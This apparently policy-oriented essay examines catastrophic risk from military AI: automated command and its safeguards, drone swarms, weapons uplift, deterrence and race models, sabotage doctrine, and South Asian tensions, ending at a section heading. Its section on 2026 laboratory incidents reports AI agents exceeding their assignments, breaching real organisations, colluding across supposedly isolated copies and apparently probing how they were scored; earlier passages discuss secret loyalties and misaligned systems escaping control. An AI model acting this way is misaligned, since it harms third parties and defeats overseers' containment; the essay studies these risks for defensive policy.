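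Half the force may be too high a threshold. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. If any one of the twenty independent posts could win alone, the yearly chance would be 18 per cent, far higher than with a single post. Dividing a force therefore helps only if the other parts can stop the one that goes wrong.

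Torges thinks armed forces will concentrate control without meaning to, as they seek more capability at lower cost. Machines don't tire, and a state whose rival automates may feel it has to follow. Autonomy is also most useful where an enemy has cut communications. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, notes that no human can then step in when the software fails.

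### Hackers, coups and misaligned systems

Torges identifies three ways a highly automated force could cause a disaster. The first is an outside hack. Today, a hacker who forges an order still needs crews to believe it and act on it, but in an automated force only the software would have to accept it.

In an insider coup, somebody who already has authority misuses it. Forethought imagines a head of state who, during tensions with a rival power, insists that new military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots may obey an illegal order. A developer could also give a system a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, although in 2025 Forethought considered this very difficult to do undetected in a prominent AI system.

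The third trigger is a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its designers did not intend. Torges puts catastrophic mistakes in the same category, and there is plenty of evidence that AI makes mistakes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, which include poor handling of uncertainty, bad planning and faults that appear only under particular conditions. Whether AI would ever try to take power is much more contested. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps: one thinks current AI is overhyped, another sees it as a powerful but manageable technology, and only the last expects systems that might escape human control.

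None of these triggers has to cause mass deaths. A coup could be almost bloodless, and a hacked force might stop working. The catastrophe would come if the new rulers used the force against the population, the country fell into civil war, or the seized weapons attacked another major power.

### Three safeguards, and why commanders may resist one

Torges borrows his safeguards from nuclear forces, which have long had to protect overwhelming power in a few hands.

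Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. One safeguard is cryptographic authentication, which uses a secret key to prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The United States protects nuclear weapons with coded locks for a similar reason. Authentication should stop a forged order, but it doesn't protect against a real commander with bad intentions or a system that misunderstands a genuine order.

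Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and keeps the whole force from sharing a weakness. Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. But a divided force is harder to coordinate, and fast coordination is one of the main reasons to automate. Buying from several suppliers may also give little protection if they all build on the same model.

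The last safeguard, soundness of command, is a check on orders from the top, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or by letting those further down refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. It is the only one of the three safeguards that protects against the legitimate commander.

Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect commanders' control. Soundness takes some of that control away, and commanders typically have to agree to it. American nuclear practice supports this view, since launch crews work under a two-person rule but the president can order a strike without anyone else's consent.

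Commanders may not always welcome the other safeguards either. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a military can make even an authentication system useless when it worries more about being unable to fire than about an unauthorised launch.

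Letting machines refuse orders is harder still. Forethought notes that military AI follows instructions while its human operators are responsible for complying with the law. To help prevent a coup, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse a leader who insisted that an order was legal. Commanders have good reason to worry that the system might refuse a lawful order in battle, or that an enemy might learn how to make it refuse. A leader could also use AI to write a convincing legal excuse. A narrow rule, such as one against operating inside the country without parliament's approval, would probably be easier to test than a general duty to obey the law.

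### How much autonomy would this take?

Present forces are far from this scenario. Humans still pilot most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, according to Choussat (2026) of the Center for AI Safety. A small drone carrying explosives usually flies for about 15 minutes, and then someone has to prepare and launch the next one. Larger machines need fuel, ammunition and repairs. A hacker who took over the command software would therefore mainly control weapons that were already armed and ready, and crews could refuse to supply more.

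Crews are a weaker check than this suggests, because they have to realise something is wrong before they would refuse. A mechanic who arms a drone for what looks like an ordinary mission has no reason to refuse. And a single attack might be enough to cause mass deaths if it hit another nuclear power's forces during a crisis.

Torges's full scenario needs much more than autonomous weapons. Software would have to turn a general aim into detailed orders for many units, without officers in between. So much of the force would have to be automated that the remaining soldiers couldn't stop the machines. For a campaign lasting weeks, machines would also have to do most of the supply and maintenance work. Some weapons can already attack without further human action, and Torges sees the start of automated command in drones that direct other drones. But no major army is close to meeting the other conditions.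 Forethought also says that its coup scenarios depend on AI much more advanced than that of 2025. It is most worried about fully autonomous systems that can replace human soldiers and are widely used.

The argument is therefore a warning about where automation could lead over the next decade or so. Ministries should take it seriously now because the command software they are already choosing may stay in service that long.

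### What the 2026 laboratory incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

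The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

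*When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, treats incidents of this kind as a warning about AI in defence. Such incidents are also relevant to Torges's safeguards. Authentication would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because nobody had forged an order to them. Containment failed because agents that were meant to be separate could communicate. More than half of the agents joined the same unauthorised attack, which suggests that many copies of a model can't be relied on to restrain one another as soldiers sometimes do.

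But the incidents are weak evidence about the weapons that armed forces use today. The agents were general-purpose systems with access to software tools, and their task was to hack. A program that recognises tanks from a drone can't write code or contact other programs. The British test ran without safeguards that a customer would normally have. The incidents don't establish a failure rate for ordinary use or prove that AI systems seek power.

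The incidents matter more for command software built on frontier models. A ministry that buys such software should at least assume that it may exceed its instructions, and test whether separate copies stay separate. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that autonomous weapons bring new risks when they rely on AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

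A large drone swarm could let a few people do what once took an army. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, written for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) considers whether swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The paper's account of the technology is out of date, but its argument about how to classify swarms still holds up fairly well.

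Kallenborn counts drones as a swarm only if they coordinate among themselves. He identifies three distinguishing features of weapons of mass destruction: they can do enormous harm, they can't reliably spare civilians, and they work through unusual means such as disease or radiation. A swarm can do enormous harm because a state can keep adding drones. If people choose the targets, the swarm may be able to spare civilians reliably. Kallenborn thinks an armed, fully autonomous swarm can't, because its software may be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. Such a swarm lacks the third feature because its explosives are ordinary, but he considers the first two enough to make it a weapon of mass destruction.

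If these swarms count as weapons of mass destruction, treaties forbid states to put them on the seabed or in outer space. But the treaties don't define the term, and a study that Kallenborn cites found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Classifying a swarm this way wouldn't show how many people it could kill.

Choussat argues that drone swarms able to kill on a mass scale are close. Armies still need human pilots largely because a drone in battle has to tell friends from enemies, see through camouflage and find a vehicle's weak points. An attacker willing to kill anyone would need none of these abilities, so much less capable software would be enough. Choussat believes such software is already, or very nearly, ready.

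Cost is probably not the main obstacle to a state using drones to kill people on a mass scale. Choussat puts the price of a simple attack drone at $500 and says 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets. At that loss rate, if each drone that got through killed one person, killing a million people would take four million drones, which would cost about $2 billion. Ukraine already makes millions of drones a year, far more than in the old forecast that Maas and colleagues relied on.

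Range is a better objection. If small drones can fly for only 15 minutes or so, an attacker has to bring millions of them close to their victims. Bigger vehicles can carry them. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* reports that in Ukraine small drones launched from uncrewed boats have destroyed expensive air defences. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that drones' range and payload have kept growing. But the vehicles carrying the drones are easier to find and shoot down than the drones themselves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* argues that modern armies are very good at stopping long-range aircraft, and that building drones to survive delivery by ballistic missile would cost far more than it was worth.

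A drone's payload matters less against people in the open than against buildings or armoured vehicles. A small drone can carry enough explosive to kill someone but not enough to destroy a shelter, so the death toll would depend heavily on how much warning people had to take shelter.

Experts disagree most about defences. Kallenborn thought swarms were a poor strategic deterrent because there were so many possible defences, citing an inventory by the Drone Center at Bard College of 537 systems for countering aerial drones. Choussat replies that jamming disrupts radio or satellite signals, which a fully autonomous drone doesn't need, and that nets and interceptors can't cover a whole city. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the war in Ukraine has disproved both the belief that superior technology would make drones decisive and the belief that air defences and jamming would quickly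 neutralise them. Wouters (2026) similarly thinks success depends on quantity and rapid adaptation as well as advanced technology, and recommends several layers of defence. A country that prepared only for today's drones could still be badly exposed.

Choussat thinks swarms would appeal most to weaker states without nuclear weapons. A government attacking its own population seems a more plausible route to a million deaths, because it already controls the ground and the air defences. Kallenborn warns that a genocidal state might use software to pick out people by visible ethnic features. Terrorists would find it much harder to make swarms on that scale. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, but Kallenborn knew of no non-state group that had developed a true swarm.

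### Biological, chemical and cyber weapons

AI could also contribute to mass deaths by helping people develop other weapons. How much it helps depends on what they already have. A state programme has trained scientists, laboratories and the ability to keep secrets, so AI might save it time or suggest new ideas. A small group with none of these needs far more than answers to technical questions.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and it sought both biological and chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far short of what the cult wanted. A lack of information was only one of its difficulties.

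The best direct evidence on beginners is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

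The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. It also doesn't cover people who already have scientific training, and newer models may help more.

The evidence about trained people is more worrying, though less direct. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. The finding suggests that a well-funded state may gain more from AI than a lone beginner, at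 least for now. The terms of reference for India's task force included biological warfare, although that was probably loose drafting.

Chemical weapons are less likely than biological ones to kill a million people. According to Kallenborn, gas caused about 90,000 deaths and more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, even though industrial powers used it for years. AI might help to find a more poisonous substance, but an attacker would still have to make a large amount of it and spread it in unpredictable weather. A contagious disease can spread by itself far beyond the place of attack. It could also reach the attacker's own population, which gives a government a strong reason not to use it but would not deter a group that wants to kill most of humanity in the same way.

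Cyberattacks rarely kill many people directly, but they could cause mass deaths by disabling hospitals and power supplies for a long time, interfering with nuclear command, or taking over automated forces. AI's contribution is clearer here than in biology because software can find and exploit weaknesses without anyone handling materials. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability and limited access to its full abilities. That rating concerns hacking skill, and even a skilled hacker still has to break into well-protected systems and keep them disabled long enough for people to die.

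The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to AI abilities that favour attackers while giving defenders better tools. This approach should work best against criminals and small groups, which mostly depend on models that others have built. A major state can develop its own models or try to steal them, and may already have laboratories and military hackers ready to use them.

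## Does seeking AI weapons for deterrence make war more likely?

In 2018 India's defence ministry asked one task force both to build a "tactical deterrent" and to mitigate catastrophic risk. These goals are compatible if Pakistan and China conclude from India's AI weapons that an attack would fail, but they conflict if either country concludes that it has to act before India gets stronger. Strategists argued about this problem long before AI, and some have analysed it mathematically.

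### The case for deterrence

Military weakness can invite attack. In February 2022 Russia sent armoured columns towards Kyiv, apparently expecting the government to fall within days. If Ukraine had already had the drones it has now, Russia might have reconsidered. Short-range drones are effective against tanks but poorly suited to capturing a foreign capital, so they can deter an invader without threatening its survival.

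A state that holds back from military AI may also face rivals that don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. India has no control over what Washington builds or how Beijing responds. If India abstained from military AI, it would probably still face Chinese systems, and its own defences would be worse.

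This argument is stronger for India than for the countries leading in AI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the United States, which fears losing such a race, may start one by pursuing superintelligence itself.

AI might also prevent wars that start from bad information. It could help monitor arms agreements, and it may be less prone to the emotions that lead people to misjudge a rival. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable.

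The cost of defence matters too. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat year after year costs more than trying to remove it once. He treats this as a separate cause of war. If AI makes defence cheaper, a government has less reason to go to war to escape the cost of deterrence.

### Why the other side may not be reassured

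A weapon can deter adversaries only if they know about it, and software is harder to display than missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A convincing demonstration might also reveal how to beat the system. If India showed exactly how its drones recognise a tank, Pakistan could paint its tanks to avoid recognition. An update can also change what a whole fleet can do overnight, so even a good estimate soon goes out of date.

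Hidden strength can cause war in two ways. Both sides may be confident of winning and so see little reason to compromise. Or each may assume the worst about the other, because most planners would rather overrate an enemy and waste some money than underrate it and risk losing a war. When both sides do this, each sees the other's precautions as proof that it was right to worry.

Fear of falling behind also shortens testing. If proper trials of a drone fleet take 18 months and a rival seems to be a year from deploying its own, somebody will suggest deploying the fleet early and finishing the trials in the field.

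Better information would help with some of this, but it doesn't always keep the peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. By 1939, Britain was much surer that it could not satisfy him.

### Jervis's two questions

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger of defensive preparations depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

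| | Rivals can tell the weapons apart | Rivals can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Very stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Some mutual fear, but both sides can still be fairly safe |
| **Attack is easier** | Peaceful states can identify themselves, though aggressors have an opening | Most dangerous: every preparation looks like a threat, and striking first pays |

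Military AI tends to make defensive weapons harder to distinguish from offensive ones. A program that spots tanks near a border can, if trained on different images, spot mobile nuclear launchers far behind it. An inspector who saw a drone carrying the program would learn little about which target it was trained to find.

It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. On land, the war in Ukraine suggests that cheap drones mostly help the defender, because they make it so dangerous to move forces forward. Cyber operations are closer to Jervis's worst case. A state can use the same knowledge of a rival's network to guard against its hackers and to shut down its radar. That knowledge may be useless once the rival fixes the flaw it depends on, which gives the state a reason to use it early.

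States have some control over how threatening they look. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres can't reach most capitals, whatever its software does. Jervis's argument therefore supports choosing AI weapons carefully more than doing without them.

### When does decline lead to war?

Jervis explains why states arm, but not why they fight. Since war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful division that leaves both sides better off than war would. Powell argues that states fight because they can't bind themselves to keep such a bargain. A state that is getting stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but its rival knows that no court will hold it to that promise later.

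In the simplest version of the argument, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war today with probability p1, but with a lower probability, p2, after B's new weapons enter service. The two sides would lose cA and cB by fighting, measured on the same scale as the prize.

If A attacks now, it can expect:

p1 − cA

If it waits, the two states divide the prize after the shift. By then B could get 1 − p2 − cB by fighting, so it won't accept less in a deal. The most that A can hope for is what remains:

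1 − (1 − p2 − cB) = p2 + cB

A therefore attacks now if p1 − cA is greater than p2 + cB, which rearranges to:

p1 − p2 > cA + cB

In other words, A attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the combined cost of the war to both sides. B's costs count because B would make concessions only to avoid them.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.60 to 0.30, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. The state gets 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 by attacking now and at most 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 by waiting. It attacks because the 0.30 fall in its chance of winning is more than the two sides' combined loss of 0.20 from war.

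The result is a war that neither side should want. B expects only 0.30 from fighting now, so both sides would prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.50 and 0.70. B might well offer A 0.55 today and promise to accept the remaining 0.45. But after the shift B could get 0.60 by fighting, so it would no longer be content with 0.45.

This derivation assumes that the states divide the prize only after the shift and that B can't concede anything to A today. If it could, a concession worth just over 0.10 would stop the attack, and B would be willing to concede up to 0.30. The concession could be money or something else, such as withdrawal from a disputed strip of land.

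The calculation also assumes A gets the best deal B would accept. If A and B instead split the gains from peace evenly, a fall half as large would be enough to make A attack.

| Case | A's chance now | A's chance later | Fall | Combined cost | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Smaller shift | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | No |
| Costlier war | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
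| A gains from surprise | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Yes |
| B is building a transformative weapon | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes |
| The same weapon, but war would be nuclear | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 | No |

The last row illustrates the case for nuclear deterrence, because no fall in A's chances could justify a war that ruined both countries. But suppose A bears half of the combined cost in that row and comes to believe that its AI can find all of B's launchers. A's expected cost then drops to zero, which leaves a combined cost of 0.50, and a fall of 0.55 in A's chances is enough to make it attack.

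A's decision to attack also depends on how likely it thinks the shift is. In the starting case, it attacks only if it puts the chance above two-thirds. For the transformative weapon (without nuclear war), the threshold is about 36 per cent, so a rumour might be enough to prompt an attack.

In Powell's own, fuller model, the states bargain repeatedly, the weaker but rising state can make concessions to its rival in the meantime, and war destroys a fraction d of whatever they are fighting over. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden shift of more than 0.25 is enough. Three separate shifts of 0.10 would not be, because the states could renegotiate after each one. The speed of a shift is therefore as important as its size, and new software can spread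 through a force much faster than new ships.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect in the model, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, peace breaks down when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its rival does.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, which gives the state good reason not to start investing. In their model, preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the state is building. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out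 not to exist. AI is easier to hide than a reactor, which adds to this uncertainty and so to the risk of war.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would start a major war over AI. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an AI race is more likely to worsen an existing dispute, especially the one over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

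### What a race does to safety

Even if nobody attacks, a race may end in disaster because the competitors take too few precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

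Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it was going to win anyway. With n teams, these two effects balance when:

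s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls when there are more rivals or more enmity between them. It rises when µ is higher, because skill then determines who wins the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own skill, the weak ones take risks. If all of them know each other's skill, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead over the second team shrinks, and hardly any when the two are close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster, with µ set at 1 except in the last row.

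| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, full enmity | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, skill counts double | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which seems to conflict with Debs and Monteiro's finding that openness keeps the peace. But the states they describe can use what they learn to stop a rival's programme. In the race model, competitors cannot stop each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. A ministry that reveals its AI to deter an attack could therefore prevent the attack but make the race more reckless.

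Although extra teams usually raise the risk, they can lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to come first.

The model fits some military AI much better than others. It assumes that the first to finish wins everything, which might be true of superintelligence but is untrue of attack drones, since Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's improvements for years. An army with badly tested drones may also lose a battle without harming the rest of the world. The model is more useful for frontier AI in command systems, where being first could matter a lot and a failure could hurt everyone.

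### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears losing such a race might try to sabotage its rival's programme instead of overtaking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

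Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to ruin a rival's AI project before it succeeds, unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens punishment after a nuclear attack. A state acting on the threat would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres or power plants.

The proposal responds to an extreme form of Powell's problem. A country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to escape nuclear deterrence altogether, and its rivals would have little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand. Sabotage offers a rival a way to keep its position with far smaller losses than a war would bring. This is also a danger, because a country that expects to lose little by attacking can feel justified in doing so over a smaller threat.

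Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough confidence in each. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent). If so, China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The argument needs all three claims to hold, and multiplying the figures, which are one researcher's guesses, gives about 25 per cent.

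Detecting a rival's progress is the hardest practical problem. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to a breakthrough, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a real breakthrough that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that had cost comparatively little to develop. Spying also makes matters worse, because an agent sent to monitor a laboratory looks just like one sent to steal from it.

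In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that frightened states would lash out with or without a doctrine. They expect the final sprint to take months or years, which leaves time to notice it, and they want rivals to accept inspections. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both the criticism and the reply.) They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a country that has already prepared its sabotage can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't.

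Unclear red lines are another difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack and everyone would know if someone had crossed it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI also finds the lines unclear and doubts that the threats are credible. A country could enlarge its AI programme in small steps, none of them big enough to start a war over.

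Hendrycks and Khoja do draw a line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They add that vague threats can work. US generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weak, though, because a blackout is easy to notice. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and an outsider would struggle to tell when humans stopped making the important decisions.

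The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI projects will become harder to hack. If covert sabotage stops working, only the threat of missile strikes remains. Critics at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

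Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat of sabotage can be useful without stopping a programme completely. The threat can push a rival towards less dangerous research and make the rival spend money on protection, and a series of small attacks would warn both sides before a large one. They also regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. That is a reasonable moral argument, but the country under attack is unlikely to accept it. Their reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed state's data centres to stop an AI project, and nobody can be confident how that state would respond.

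Other RAND researchers would rather make falling behind in AI less dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States strengthen itself to withstand a rival's lead. Such resilience reduces the fall from p1 to p2 in the preventive-war condition. This seems the safer plan, provided a country can survive a rival's lead in AI.

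### India, Pakistan and China

India and Pakistan have much less time than the superpowers to respond to a missile attack, because a ballistic missile can cross from one to the other in roughly five to ten minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan did not fire back, but there was only one missile and the two countries were not in a crisis. Software that recommended a response within a minute would have had to assess these circumstances correctly in that time.

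The conflict of May 2025 was far more dangerous. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets inside Pakistan. The two countries fired missiles and large numbers of drones at each other until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Nuclear deterrence didn't prevent the four days of fighting, though it may well have limited it. Drones probably made the early steps easier, because a government that loses a drone has no captured pilot to explain to the public. Both governments claimed to have won. If they believe their own accounts, each may enter the next crisis expecting to do well, which would make compromise harder.

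India's and Pakistan's plans since then look like Jervis's security dilemma. In August 2025, within days of each other, Pakistan announced a new rocket force for its army and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a national shield against air and missile attack, to be ready by 2035. Both countries called their projects defensive, but a Pakistani planner could reasonably worry that the shield is meant to intercept the few missiles Pakistan would have left after an Indian first strike. The shield will presumably need AI to tell missiles from decoys, and Pakistan won't be able to inspect that software.

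The preventive-war condition implies that Pakistan, which has by far the smaller economy, would have more reason to fear decline. Nuclear war would do it so much damage that a deliberate attack makes no sense, as in the last row of the table. It is more likely to plan to use its nuclear weapons sooner.

After a crisis with Pakistan in 2001–02, Indian officers developed plans for quick, limited invasions that would stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that it says can carry a nuclear warhead, to deter such an invasion. India had wanted a more usable conventional threat, and Pakistan responded by lowering the point at which a war might turn nuclear. This precedent did not involve AI, but a fleet of autonomous drones built for quick raids could easily provoke the same response.

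India also needs forces that could hold off the Chinese army in the Himalayas, and these are larger than it needs against Pakistan. Pakistan can't be sure where India will send them, and an Indian promise to keep them in the north would be hard to believe during a crisis in Kashmir. China, meanwhile, is arming against the United States. An American advance in AI could therefore lead to a Chinese one, then an Indian one, and finally alarm Pakistan, even if American planners had not considered Pakistan.

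China may also take part more directly. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the May fighting. Pakistan's army chief dismissed talk of outside help. If Singh was right, Indian commanders in a future crisis won't know whether they are facing Pakistan's sensors and software or China's, and Pakistan could base a decision on an error from a Chinese system.

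MAIM-style sabotage seems less relevant in South Asia for now, since neither India nor Pakistan leads the development of frontier models. But Delaney observes that a country with no hope of competing in AI has more reason to sabotage those that can. He is referring to Russia, but Pakistan could one day reason the same way about India.

### When does a deterrent become a transformative weapon?

If a "tactical deterrent" means forces that make an attack across the border fail, it doesn't have to change the balance of power. Such forces could include sensors in mountain passes, software that spots an advancing column and short-range drones to stop it. They lower the attacker's chance of success and increase its losses, but the attacker can still defend itself about as well as before, so p2 in the preventive-war condition hardly changes.

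A transformative weapon changes what a rival can expect from every future dispute. Software that could track all of Pakistan's mobile launchers would do this, even if India built it only to feel safer. The task force's goal was to "visualize" such weapons, which may have meant only studying them, as any ministry should study what might be used against it. But foreign governments may not see much difference between a secret study and a secret weapons programme. By the earlier calculation, a declining state could be tempted to attack if it believed there was a little over a one-in-three chance that its rival had such a programme.

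Seeking an AI weapon for deterrence increases catastrophic risk when the weapon threatens a rival's retaliatory forces, when it works only if used first, or when the ministry skips tests to get it sooner. Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. An enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it, so a ministry that insists on hiding a new system should consider whether the system is really meant for deterrence.

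India can't always solve this problem by choosing modest weapons, because a weapon that is modest against one neighbour may be transformative against the other. By outside estimates in 2025, China had about 600 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170. A missile shield that could stop 100 warheads would barely weaken China's deterrent. But if Pakistan had already lost half its arsenal to a first strike, the shield could stop every warhead it had left.

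## How do other countries' defence plans treat catastrophic risk?

India's defence ministry made reducing catastrophic risk one of its goals in 2018 but gave no office the job. Most other defence plans don't use the phrase, but some describe the same dangers in different words. It helps to compare the official texts on five points: which risk each one names, whose AI it treats as the danger, which body is responsible, what that body must do, and whether it gets money or a deadline.

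The answers are based on what governments have published, which isn't always what their armed forces do. The United States publishes more than most countries, including reports on its own failures, so gaps in its policy are much easier to find than gaps in Chinese or Russian policy.

### The American commission and Task Force Lima

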